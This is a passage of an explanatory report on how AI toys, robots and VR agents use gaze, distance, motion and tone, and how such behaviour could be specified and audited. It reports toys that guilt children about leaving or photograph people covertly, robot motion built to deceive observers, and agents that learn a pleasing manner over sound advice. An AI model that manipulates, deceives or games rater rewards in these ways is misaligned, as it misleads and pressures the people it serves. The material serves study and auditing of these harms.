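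Researchers have estimated such a rate for text. ExpertClick's *AI Companions for Kids* (2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 1,200 real farewells in companion apps. The share that received a manipulative reply ranged from 14% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. A comparable study of toys would need video of each goodbye, because a transcript would include Miko's remark about the square but not its frightened face.

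The testers were adults who had planned to provoke the toys, so their report shows what the toys did but not how children responded. A five-year-old might stay longer, ignore the face or laugh at it. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates children's media, 56% of parents explicitly did not want AI toys to serve as companions, while 22% did. The group argues that the toys are designed to create emotional attachment.

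### Listening and photographing without an invitation

Some toys intruded on people through their microphones. Curio's Grok listened whenever it was on, and it surprised the 2025 testers by joining their conversations, once to comment on another toy. Kumma recorded only while someone held down a button in its paw. When a toy listens is a design choice, and it could differ even between toys that use the same language model.

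PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a robotic pet called Ropet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in "Minor Mode", which the company says prevents new photos. This resembles what Danaher calls hidden state deception, because the toy appeared to lack an ability that it was using. The cause could have been a software fault or a setting that never did what the company claimed.

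| Reported behaviour | Product | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened face when a tester asked to go | Miko 3 | Could be a model, a script or misheard speech |
| Nursery rhyme when a tester wanted to play with friends | Miko 3 | Could be a deliberate feature or a misunderstood request |
| Joining a nearby conversation | Curio's Grok | Its microphone was always on by design |
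| Photographs in Minor Mode | Ropet | Could be a software fault or a false description of the setting |
| Sexual content and directions to knives | GoLabs panda and Alilo bunny | Safety filters became less reliable in longer conversations |

The results for Kumma, a toy bear, suggest that companies can fix a toy's inappropriate answers after someone exposes them. In 2025 the bear discussed sex at length, and its maker temporarily suspended sales. In 2026 the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The Alilo bunny gave sexually explicit answers in both years. The 2026 results reported by Daily Voice cover content and privacy, so they don't show whether toys still object when users say goodbye.

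Common Sense Media also focused on content when it tested AI toys. It judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children, in categories such as self-harm, drugs and risky advice. Testers can apply these categories to a sentence fairly easily, but none of them covers a frightened expression.

*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports Amazon's statement that brands selling AI toys now need its approval in advance and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The campaign group Fairplay says that Amazon removed products from Miko, Curio, Ropet and other makers, although a few AI toys remained on sale. AI companions marketed to adults also remained.

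### Humanoids near crowds

Reports of unwanted approaches by humanoids are harder to interpret than the toy tests, because nobody planned the encounters or knew in advance what to record. In February 2025, a widely shared video from a festival in China showed a Unitree humanoid lurching toward spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. Some news outlets called it an attack in their headlines. The organisers blamed a malfunction, and the robot may just have stumbled.

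A video can't show whether a motor failed or the robot received a bad movement command, or whether that command came from software or from a person with a controller. Investigators would need the robot's logs and the operator's inputs. Without them, the festival video is evidence that a humanoid can frighten people and could hurt them, but not that an AI system chose to approach anyone.

### What closeness means in social VR

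In social VR, people meet through avatars in shared virtual spaces. In *Safety vs. Social Image*, Zhang, Killough and colleagues (2026) asked 11 disabled people to help design protection against harassment in social VR. Five had experienced harassment there related to their disability, and two others had witnessed it. The harasser in the study was an avatar the researchers had prepared, so the results describe people's reactions to a body that comes close, not the behaviour of any AI character.

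Participants entered a virtual café with an avatar that had, for example, a cane, a wheelchair or a symbol of an invisible disability. A harasser made a remark about a disabled person being there, gave a thumbs-down, or changed into a mocking avatar in a wheelchair. If the participant's avatar had a cane or wheelchair, the harasser also made pushing or snatching gestures. Each kind of harassment took place in all four of Hall's distance zones, and participants rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5.

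Participants felt less safe as the harasser came closer. Distance had a much larger effect on the ratings than the kind of harassment did (a partial eta squared of 0.41 against 0.07, where anything above 0.14 counts as large). The effect of distance did not differ significantly between kinds of harassment.

In interviews, participants said distance helped them tell whom the behaviour was aimed at. From far away, a thumbs-down could be meant for someone behind them, and eight of the 11 couldn't tell who the target was. Up close, they had no doubt. The gesture's meaning therefore depended on distance, much as the meaning of the robotic nurse's touch depended on what the robot said it was for. An auditor who checked only whether an agent had made a forbidden gesture would miss this difference in meaning.

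Six participants said that having an unknown avatar very close was uncomfortable, whatever it did. This agrees with a 2003 experiment by Bailenson and colleagues, in which people moved away when a virtual human walked into their space. Two participants added that closeness can be worse in VR than in person, because avatars can pass through each other.

The study is less useful for choosing an exact limit. Nine of the 11 participants said that harassment became intolerable in the personal zone, which begins at about 1.2 m. But safety ratings did not differ significantly between the social and personal zones (p = 0.205). The clear drop between neighbouring zones came at the intimate distance, inside 0.46 m. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a smaller drop further out. The researchers also marked the zones on the floor in green, yellow, orange and red, which may have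 suggested to participants where they should feel threatened.

In 2022, Meta introduced a "Personal Boundary" that keeps a fixed minimum distance between avatars, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it also blocks welcome contact. Some disabled users like it when others approach to ask about their avatar's cane or wheelchair. The researchers therefore showed participants four kinds of protection: a label explaining the cane or symbol, a sign about respectful language, a request for consent before anyone touches the avatar's equipment, and a defence that freezes a harasser.

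Some participants cared more about appearing sociable than about their own safety, and preferred less confrontational protection. People like them might not report an agent that stood too close, for fear of seeming unfriendly. The reception robot that learned from complaints would then treat the lack of complaints as approval.

### Dementia care and the deceptions people accept

People with dementia may be especially likely to misunderstand what a robot is. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies in which people with dementia met physical social robots. It identified three categories of design cue that might contribute to deception and one that might break the illusion. The studies did not provide enough evidence to show which specific cues deceive people.

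Nineteen of the 26 studies lasted at least two weeks, and one lasted up to nine months, so the encounters weren't too short. In 21 of the studies, people interacted with the robot freely instead of following set activities. But the studies weren't designed to isolate the effect of a robot's eyes, voice or movement. They also relied partly on what caregivers and researchers observed, which is weak evidence of what the person believed. A woman who strokes a robotic animal and talks to it may think it is alive, or she may know it is a machine and enjoy pretending.

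Differing definitions of deception add to the difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe one view on which a robot deceives people whenever it suggests a mental or emotional ability that it lacks. On a narrower view, a robot deceives people only if its design misleads someone into believing that it is a real human or animal. If a robotic pet seems pleased when a resident strokes it, and she knows that it is a machine, it deceives her on the first view but not on the second.

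*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 498 people judged written scenarios based on Danaher's three kinds of deception. People disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a visitor. They were most accepting of a care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. Their judgments of a shop robot that pretended to feel pain while moving furniture fell between the two.

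Some caregivers already tell comforting lies. Wang and colleagues mention a man who told his wife he was going shopping because she became upset whenever he said goodbye. His lie spared her distress, whereas Miko's frightened face could make a child upset about leaving. Both are deceptive, but the difference in who benefits may explain why people would accept the lie and object to the face.

The survey supports Danaher's view that hidden recording is the most serious kind of deception, and it suggests that people would object to Ropet's unexpected photographs. But its participants read about the hidden camera, while a visitor to a real house might never learn of it and so would not object. The scenarios also described obvious acts, and people might judge subtler ones, such as a slightly warmer tone or a longer look, differently.

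### Missing records and missing complaints

Older toy hazards are counted systematically. Murray and colleagues report that American emergency rooms handle at least 150,000 toy-related injuries and deaths a year among children aged 14 and under. In the first half of 2025, US regulators issued violation notices for 498 shipments of toys, 65 of them for excessive lead content. No comparable shared register exists for staring, crowding or a frightened expression, so the known cases come mainly from campaigners' tests, news stories and videos that happened to spread.

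Such cases are poor evidence of how common a problem is. People are more likely to post a video of a robot lurching at a crowd than of one standing slightly too near. Consumer groups may choose products they already suspect. Dividing the known incidents by the number of robots shipped would not give a meaningful rate, because many incidents go unreported and nobody counts the hours robots spend near people.

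The records that companies give parents can leave out physical behavior entirely. Curio provides transcripts of a child's conversations but says it promptly deletes the audio, which would remove the child's tone of voice. Miko's app gave parents a summary of activities instead of a transcript, and reported 19 minutes of use in a week when testers had used the robot for more than an hour. A parent would not learn from either kind of record that the toy had covered its face when the child wanted to leave.

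People also can't report influence they didn't notice, such as the false gaze in Bailenson's VR experiments. If a shop's virtual agent used the same method, its customers probably wouldn't complain.

The reports from use therefore support the experiments best where people can see what is happening, as with an avatar that comes too close or a toy that objects to being left. They do not show whether a deployed agent's posture, gaze or mimicry has changed what anyone believed or bought. To find out, a company would have to vary these while keeping the agent's words the same, then compare customers' later decisions.

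## Specifying how an agent should look, move and speak

Someone has to write down how an agent should behave before anyone can tell whether it stood too close or looked at a customer for too long. An engineer can do this with numerical limits, a formula for how people interpret movement, a list of named gestures and glances, or general principles supplemented by people's ratings.

### Margins for distance and force

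The simplest requirement is a numerical limit, such as a minimum distance that the agent must keep. The margin at any moment is the actual distance minus the required distance, so a negative margin means that the agent is too close. An encounter passes if the margin is never negative.

Suppose a reception robot must stay at least 1.0 m from a visitor, and an engineer records its distance once a second during two approaches.

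| Time | First approach | Margin | Second approach | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | +1.0 m | 2.0 m | +1.0 m |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | +0.5 m | 1.6 m | +0.6 m |
| 2 s | 1.2 m | +0.2 m | 1.2 m | +0.2 m |
| 3 s | 1.1 m | +0.1 m | 0.9 m | −0.1 m |
| 4 s | 1.3 m | +0.3 m | 1.4 m | +0.4 m |
| Smallest margin | | +0.1 m (passes) | | −0.1 m (fails) |

The average distance is 1.42 m in both approaches, so a rule about the average would not distinguish them. The engineer would also miss the violation if they recorded the distance only every two seconds, so the requirement has to state how often to measure it.

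Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define a similar margin for the force of a robot's touch:

force margin = 1 − (actual force ÷ maximum allowed force)

If the limit were 50 newtons, a push of 40 newtons would have a margin of 0.2 and a push of 60 newtons would have a margin of −0.2. The margin has no unit, so engineers can define margins for pressure or acceleration in the same way and compare them. The limit depends on the person and the task. For example, a limit for contact near a premature baby's head needs its own medical evidence.

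The formula can miss some injuries. It adds up forces with their directions, so equal forces from opposite sides cancel out. A gripper that squeezed a finger from both sides could therefore have a perfect margin of 1. Pagliarani and colleagues state that clamping, sharp objects and heat need separate criteria.

A robot also has to choose a movement before it knows what the margin will be. Pagliarani and colleagues propose that it predict a pessimistic value for the smallest margin of each possible action. If the designers tolerate a 5% error rate, the real margin should fall below the prediction in at most 50 of 1,000 trials. The robot acts only if the predicted value is above zero, and otherwise switches to a safe fallback. The designers should also report how far the predictions usually fall below the real margins, because a robot could meet the 5% target by predicting such low margins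 that it rarely hands anyone anything.

In February 2022, Meta's *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues* announced the same default gap for everybody, almost 4 feet (1.2 m) between avatars, about where Hall's personal zone ends. If someone tried to come closer, the software stopped their forward movement, according to Engadget's *Meta adds 'personal boundaries' to Horizon Worlds and Venues to fight harassment*. Avatars could still move past each other, so nobody could trap another user in a doorway.

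Users could not switch off the personal boundary in Horizon Worlds at first. After they gave feedback, Meta offered three settings and made "On for Non-Friends" the default, as Engadget's *Meta gives you more control over personal boundaries in Horizon Worlds* reports. The right distance therefore depended on whether two users were friends, which a distance sensor can't detect. According to Meta's *Understand the personal boundary setting in worlds*, avatars still keep a small gap when the setting is off, and children must keep the boundary on at all times.

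Software controls every position in a virtual world, so it can make a negative distance margin impossible. A robot's designers can't do that, because a person may walk into the robot or move faster than it can brake. They need the force margin for cases where the distance margin fails. They also have less reason to make the force margin optional, since a patient who likes a firm grip still needs protection from injury.

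VR also needs a limit on how much of one person's movement is blended into another's avatar. If the blending ratio is 0.3 and movement scales proportionally, a leader who raises a hand by 50 cm raises the follower's virtual hand by about 15 cm. Liu and colleagues want a maximum ratio that keeps users in control of their bodies and prevents disorientation.

A limit based only on disorientation would be too high, because a 0.3 blend went unnoticed while leaders dominated the conversation. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the blend below the level people would notice. A rule against covert influence should therefore set the default blend to zero and let a person raise it for a purpose they understand. For instance, Liu and colleagues have designed a boxing task in which a clinician's arm movements help a patient with Parkinson's disease start a punch.

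### A formula for what a movement reveals

A robot can keep its distance and still mislead people about where it is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this to handwriting, which is predictable when people use their usual scrawl in a diary and legible when they write for someone else to read.

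The formulas assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Let *C* be the cost of a movement. In the example below it is the length of the path, as in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026). The predictability of a whole movement is

predictability = exp(−*C*)

so longer paths are less predictable. To model what an observer infers partway through, the formula gives each possible goal a weight:

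weight = exp(−(path so far + distance left to the goal − direct distance from the start to the goal))

The part in brackets is the length of the detour if the robot is heading for that goal. If the observer initially thinks all the goals are equally likely, the probability of a goal is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), with one cup on the right at (3, 4) and another on the left at (−3, 4), both 5 units away. The robot moves in a straight line to each of the points below.

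| Robot's position | Path so far | Distance left to right cup | Distance left to left cup | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.92 | 0.92 |
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 0.50 |
| (−1.5, 2) | 2.50 | 4.92 | 2.50 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the right cup involves no detour, so its weight is exp(0), or 1. The left cup would involve a detour of 2.42, so its weight is exp(−2.42), or about 0.09. The probability of the right cup is 1 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.92.

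The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability of the true goal, with early moments counting more:

legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal | movement up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

*f*(*t*) can be the time remaining, which is largest at the start. A robot can raise this score by exaggerating its movement. After it travels one unit straight toward the right cup, an observer would assign that cup a probability of 0.69. If it travelled one unit directly to the right instead, the probability would be 0.77, but its full path would be longer and therefore less predictable.

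The formula rewards exaggeration too much. The path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the formula does not penalize wandering. At (10, 0), far beyond both cups, it still gives the right cup a probability of 0.996, though a real person would probably wonder whether the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how much the path can exaggerate. They tested this limit by showing 297 people a moving dot with one of seven levels of permitted exaggeration. Legibility rose until the fourth level and then leveled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the fourth level, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

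The cost function is harder to choose than the cap. In another experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, people generally recognised the goal of an exaggerated reach sooner than that of a direct one, but the effect was small. When a two-armed robot called HERB performed the reaches, people did not find the direct one more predictable. The researchers then asked five people how they expected HERB to reach for the object. Each imagined a different movement, and one thought HERB would push against the other object for support. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa add in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that such formulas assume an observer who sees everything, whereas a real person sees the robot from one side.

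The distances in the formula also need calibrating. If every distance in the cup example were halved, the probability would fall from 0.92 to 0.77, although the movement would have the same shape. A requirement such as "legibility of at least 0.8" therefore means little until someone has checked the formula against real people's guesses.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest estimating people's expectations from data instead of assuming a cost function. People demonstrate how they would want the robot to move, and a model learns which movements are likely. The researchers then adjust the model toward movements that people let the robot finish without intervening. This step has the same weakness as the reception robot that learned from complaints, because people may let a movement continue out of politeness or because they noticed the problem too late. Pagliarani and colleagues treat the result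 as a proxy that needs checking against how much the robot surprises people and how well they can anticipate it.

### Ambiguous and decoy motion

An engineer can use the same formula to hide a robot's goal. Suppose the robot's goal is the right cup. In ambiguous motion, the robot first moves straight up the middle, as in the second row of the table, so an observer can only guess which cup it will reach for. In decoy motion, it first moves toward the left cup, as in the third row, which makes the observer 92% sure that the goal is the left cup.

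Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa tested such movements in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) and extended the work in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). Six people first drew deceptive paths for a dot, and in 67% of cases they exaggerated the movement toward the wrong goal. The decoy paths generated from the formula also deceived people. In a comparison with 313 people, decoy motion was more deceptive than ambiguous motion, and both were more deceptive than switching back and forth between the goals.

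In a further experiment, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles a robot arm was reaching for and grab it first. The robot's movements were not misleading in two practice rounds, but then it made a decoy movement. Afterwards, people trusted it less but rated it a better opponent. Five of the 12 did not think the robot had deceived them on purpose. Two of these attributed the deception to a programmer, and three gave a mechanical explanation, such as that the arm had to stretch that way, which would be harder to do for a lie in words.

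In an online experiment, 51 people each watched six robot movements, guessing the goal each time and then seeing the true one. The decoy fooled everyone in the first round, but people learned to see through it, and by the last round it worked less well than ambiguous motion. The most deceptive robot overall used the decoy in some rounds and moved legibly in others, so people kept believing it. A rule that required a robot to be legible on average would permit this, so the rule should require every movement to be legible, just as the distance rule uses the smallest margin.

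More recent planners can vary how much a movement reveals about a robot's intent. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a model with a setting that ranges from −1 for the most ambiguous movement to 1 for the most legible. They tested it only in simulation, without human observers. If a product had such a setting, its specification would have to state who may change it and how low they may set it.

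In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) planned single movements that inform one observer and mislead another. Their planner receives the area each observer can see and a score for each observer from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). In one simulation with a friendly and a hostile observer, a straight path had a legibility of 0.438 for both. The planner's decoy path raised this to 0.539 for the friendly observer and lowered it to 0.294 for the hostile one. A path outside the hostile observer's view was as legible to the friendly observer as the decoy path.

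The method worked because the two observers saw partly different areas. When one observer's view lay inside the other's, the planner had to compromise, and the movement became less legible to the friendly observer than a straight path. In VR, software can show each viewer a different movement, but a robot has to rely on where people are standing. The simulations used a flat, empty space and observers who stayed still, so the method may not work in a busy shop. Even so, the results show that a legibility requirement must name who needs to understand the movement, because otherwise a designer could meet it by informing staff while misleading customers.

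### Naming gestures and glances

A formula about reaching for cups has no place for a nod or a smile. The Behavior Markup Language, which dates from the 2000s, describes such behaviour in symbols. It names each behaviour, such as a gaze, a gesture or a posture, and uses shared moments to synchronise them. One such moment is the stroke, the main part of a gesture. For the invented sales agent, a description in this style might contain the following:

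| Behaviour | Target | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Speech: "This excludes water damage" | Visitor | Starts at once |
| Gaze | Contract | From the start of the sentence to "excludes" |
| Pointing gesture | List of exclusions | Stroke falls on "excludes" |
| Gaze | Visitor | From "damage" until the visitor replies |

An engineer can write rules for these symbols that would be awkward to write for joint angles. For example, a rule might allow the agent to point only at something it is talking about, or forbid it from changing its posture while it states a price. Software can check such rules before the body moves.

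A behavior's name specifies little about how the agent performs it. A "nod" can be brisk or slow, and "look at visitor" can produce a glance or a stare, depending on the animation software. A specification therefore also needs numerical limits on speed, size and duration. The symbols don't record why the agent does something, which matters for persuasion.

Language models can now write directions for an agent's voice and gestures along with its words. Wan, Song and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents*, built a virtual teacher in which GPT-4o adds tags to its answers. A speech tag can slow the voice by 10%, raise its pitch by 3% or insert a pause of half a second. A gesture tag selects from a library of nine movements for thinking, emphasising or summarising. Another program turns the tags into sound and movement. GPT-4o receives rules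 and examples for using the tags, and these instructions also specify how the teacher should speak and move.

Wan and colleagues had 36 students talk to four versions of the teacher in VR, which combined varied or plain speech with varied or plain gestures. Students found the expressive versions more engaging and less tiring, and felt they learned more from them. These results came from questionnaires and interviews, so they don't show whether students actually learned more.

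The teacher also shows how a tag can mislead. When it explains a difficult concept, it may pause, say "umm" and make a thinking gesture. This usefully warns the student that the material is hard, but it also suggests that the teacher is struggling to find an answer that GPT-4o may already have written. Wan and colleagues cite research in which agents used filler words to make delays less noticeable. A filler that covers a real delay is more honest, because the system is still producing its answer. A designer could allow the thinking tag only while the system is waiting for a result.

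A limited library restricts what the model can do, since an agent without a "lean in" tag can't choose to lean in. But an agent can still use nine harmless gestures in a biased way. Suppose a sales agent uses the emphasis gesture for eight out of ten benefits and two out of ten exclusions. Each gesture would follow the rules, so the specification would also need a rule about the pattern, such as equal emphasis for facts of equal importance to the customer. Someone would then have to judge which facts are equally important. The approach also works only if the system produces tags, because a vision-language-action model that outputs movements directly has no list of gestures to restrict.

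### Principles, and what raters reward

No list of rules can cover every situation, so designers also write general principles. Lewis and colleagues apply eight principles of puppetry to robots, one of which is that a robot meant to seem alive should appear to breathe. If it takes a small breath before lifting a box, a co-worker can tell that it is about to move. Quick, shaky breaths can make it look anxious.

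The first kind of breath gives the co-worker accurate information, while the second expresses an emotion that the robot presumably doesn't have. Both follow from the same principle, because Lewis and colleagues wrote it to make robots expressive, not to decide which expressions are acceptable. In another puppetry technique, "passing the ball", one puppet looks or gestures toward another so that the audience will look there too. A robot could use it to draw people's attention to a fire exit or away from a cheaper product.

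Pagliarani and colleagues propose that a robot's appearance and manner should match what it can actually do, a principle that better suits safety. They suggest testing this by comparing people's estimates of a robot's abilities with measurements. If patients think a robot succeeds in 95% of handovers and it really succeeds in 80%, its manner may be leading them to overestimate it. The test makes a vague principle more precise, but only for abilities that someone can measure. A sagging shoulder after a refusal suggests that the robot is disappointed, and there is no success rate to compare that impression with.

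Designers can also let people judge examples instead of writing the principle out in full. Raters watch two clips of an agent and choose the better one. Software learns to predict their choices, and training favours behaviour with high predicted ratings. This can capture qualities that are hard to put into words, such as a pause that feels natural. But raters may reward a pleasing manner even when it doesn't improve the agent's advice.

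Suppose raters prefer a warm voice to a flat one 60% of the time when the advice is the same. When the voice is the same, they prefer suitable advice to unsuitable advice only 55% of the time, because they can't easily tell which advice is suitable. If the two effects add up in the usual statistical model of such choices, raters will prefer unsuitable advice in a warm voice to suitable advice in a flat one about 55% of the time. Ideally, training would produce an agent with both a warm voice and suitable advice. But warming the voice increases the reward more and is probably easier, so the voice may improve first and most.

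Research on trust in robots gives reasons to expect this problem. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study in which cuteness made robot faces seem more trustworthy, and a caregiving study in which one short encounter with a soft gripper increased trust in robots. Neither cuteness nor softness shows that a robot works well. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which legible movement increased trust and comfort, so even an honest style can lead people to trust a robot in matters unrelated to that style.

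Low trust ratings don't reliably protect people either. In another study that Pagliarani and colleagues cite, people rated a visibly faulty home robot as less trustworthy but still complied with its requests, some of which were irreversible or affected their privacy. From the ratings alone, a developer would have concluded that people were suitably wary. Raters could judge the advice from a transcript and the delivery from a clip, so that a warm voice couldn't raise the score for the advice. The developer would still need to examine customers' later decisions to learn whether the delivery had pressured them.

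### Why covert persuasion is hardest to specify

The four approaches suit different failures:

| Approach | Boundary violations | Misleading movement | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | Good for distance, force and length of gaze, once someone has chosen the limit | Poor | Only crude forms, such as a long stare |
| Legibility formulas | Can require an early sign that the robot is approaching | Good for a known list of goals | Poor, unless the hidden aim is on the list |
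| Named gestures | Can ban touching or following | Can ban some false signals | Can reveal uneven emphasis |
| Principles and ratings | Can cover unusual cases, but vaguely | Can cover unusual cases, but vaguely | Can forbid it in words, but raters may reward it |

None of these specifications can reliably forbid covert persuasion, because the same gesture can inform one person and manipulate another. Suppose a sales agent points at a list of benefits. This helps a customer who hasn't found the list. If the customer has just started to read the exclusions, it distracts them from a reason not to buy. The distance, the path of the hand and the name of the gesture are identical. Both gestures would also score highly on a legibility formula, since anyone can see where the agent is pointing.

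A designer could instead specify that the agent's manner may depend on what it is saying and on what the customer needs in order to understand it, but not on which choice earns the company more. If a shop sells two warranties and swaps the commissions it earns on them, the agent should describe each one exactly as before. It could still sound urgent when it warns about a faulty battery, because the urgency comes from what it is saying.

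This rule would catch an agent that reads the commissions in its instructions and speaks more warmly about the more profitable warranty. It would miss one that presses equally hard for both, so the comparison has to include the option of buying nothing. It could also miss an agent that learned in training to lean in because doing so produced sales, since that agent may keep leaning in regardless of the commissions in its instructions. For such an agent, the requirement has to cover the reward used in training as well as the behaviour customers see.

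## Auditing nonverbal behaviour, and the rules that apply

An auditor of a sales agent needs to know what the agent's manner depends on and whether that manner changes what customers decide. The auditor can use logs and simulated conversations to show, for instance, that the agent speaks more warmly about the warranty that earns a higher commission. Showing that this warmth makes customers more likely to buy the warranty takes an experiment with hundreds of people.

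### What to record

The audit starts with a log of the agent's behaviour as well as its words.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Commanded motion | What the software told the body to do |
| Executed motion | What the body actually did |
| Gaze target | Whom or what the agent looked at, and for how long |
| Distance | How close the agent came, and whether it or the person moved |
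| Prosody | Whether its voice softened or sped up at particular words |
| Sensed user state | Whether it behaved differently toward people it took to be hesitant |
| Objective in force | Which instruction or reward it was following at the time |

A robot's executed motion can differ from the motion it was commanded to make. Pagliarani and colleagues note that soft robots store elastic energy and recoil, so the surface that touches a person may not move as commanded. Records of both motions would have helped to explain why the humanoid at the Chinese festival lurched toward the crowd.

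All the records need the same clock, because a step toward the customer on the word "regret" means something different from the same step two seconds later. In VR, the log also has to include what each visitor saw. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. A robot with 88 joints, like UBTech's U1, would produce about 250 megabytes an hour if it stored each joint's commanded and actual position 100 times a second, using four bytes per reading.

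Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry a recorder of this kind, equivalent to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and internal states so that investigators could work out why an accident happened. This is useful when a robot hits someone. But a customer who bought a warranty because the agent leaned in may be satisfied, and then nobody has a reason to check the recording. An auditor therefore has to examine a random sample of ordinary encounters as well as those that led to complaints.

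A log of an agent's nonverbal behaviour and what it sensed about its users is a privacy risk. Deleting names doesn't make the log anonymous, since software can identify people by their movements. A robot also records bystanders who never spoke to it. The most sensitive part may be the agent's guesses about who was afraid or unsure, but without them an auditor could not tell whether the agent targeted those people.

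A company can reduce the risk by storing the agent's movements in full but the person's movements only as a distance and a broad label, and by deleting both after a fixed period. A companion robot that keeps its data at home could calculate totals, such as the average length of its gaze, and send only those to the auditor. But the auditor could not check whether a customer labelled "hesitant" had been hesitant.

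### Keeping the words fixed

Before involving people, the auditor can run the agent through versions of the same conversation that differ in one fact, such as the commission or whether the simulated customer sounds unsure. If the logs show that the agent moves closer when the commission rises, its manner depends on something it should ignore. The auditor needs to run each version many times because a model's behaviour varies between identical runs.

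A matched-pair test with people then keeps the words fixed and changes only the delivery. The auditor randomly assigns people to hear an offer from an agent that leans in or from one that doesn't, then compares how many in each group accept and, a week or two later, how many cancel.

The deliveries must differ only in the intended way. Miller and colleagues show how to do this for speech. They tested automated judges by keeping the words fixed and varying the tone. For the important lines in their longer conversations, they generated several synthetic recordings and kept one that passed checks using emotion-recognition software and measurements such as pitch and speaking rate. When they replaced the synthetic users with human speech in the shorter test, the judges made a similar mix of errors. An auditor of gestures could check the executed motion in the same way.

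The test needs more people than most laboratory studies had. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the acceptance rates under the two deliveries. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the delivery has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. For a rise from 40% to 50%,

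*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

so the test needs about 770 people in total. Many of the robot and VR experiments had between 8 and 35 people per group. With 20 in each, a test of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if acceptance goes from 40% to about 80%.

The invented sales agent raised acceptance from 40% to 46% by leaning in, and an auditor would need about 1,064 people per group to detect the increase. But most of the effect was on hesitant visitors, whose acceptance rose from 20% to 40%. An auditor who knew which visitors were hesitant would need only 79 of them per group, which is a strong reason to log the sensed user state. The auditor should choose the subgroup in advance, because checking 20 subgroups will produce about one false alarm even if the delivery has no effect.

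A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the agent's behaviour has no effect. If 385 people in each group accepted at the same rate of 40%, the true difference could still plausibly be as large as 7 percentage points in either direction. The auditor should report that range, and the regulator or company should decide before the test how large an effect it is willing to miss.

Showing both deliveries to the same people would require fewer participants, but they might notice the change and react to that instead. Telling people they are in a trial may also make them more wary. The best compromise is probably to get their consent to a trial of sales agents without describing the two deliveries, then explain the difference afterwards and let them cancel any purchase.

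### Human raters and automated judges

Nobody can run an experiment on every gesture, so auditors also need people or software to review recordings. People disagree about tone. In the short recordings that Miller and colleagues tested, seven independent listeners chose the fitting reply between 54% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If five raters were each right 63% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 73% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because raters tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous recordings.

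Raters who watch a video also can't feel crowded by the agent, so their ratings are more useful for questions with a visible answer, such as whether it looked away when the customer asked about exclusions. An auditor can mix in clips with a known answer to see which raters are paying attention.

Automated judges are cheaper but unreliable. On the same short recordings, the best one's accuracy fell from 65% to 55% without an instruction to attend to emotion. Two auditors who word the request differently could therefore get different results from the same model, so an audit report should include the exact instructions. For now, software is better suited to measuring distance or speaking rate and selecting unusual encounters for people to review. The auditor should also have people review some randomly chosen encounters, since otherwise nobody will discover what the software misses.

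### Monitoring after release

An agent can change after its audit if the company updates the model, alters the sales target or lets the agent keep learning. The company can detect this by giving a small random share of customers a plain, fixed delivery and comparing their responses with those of other customers. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a month and gives 500 of them the plain version. If the acceptance rate is 40% with the plain version and 46% with the agent's usual manner, the shop has about a three in four chance of detecting the difference within a month, without recruiting test participants. The comparison should include cancellations, because acceptance rates alone show only which manner sells more.

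Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a single unexplained lunge may matter more than many normal trials. If a robot doesn't lunge in 1,000 encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that met 200 people a day would lunge at about four of them each week. Averages from a pre-release test are therefore a poor guide to rare events, and the company has to keep collecting reports and logs after release.

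### What the rules cover

The table shows the rules as they stood in December 2026. None of them sets a maximum length of gaze or bans a particular tone of voice.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach the agent's gaze, distance and tone? | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
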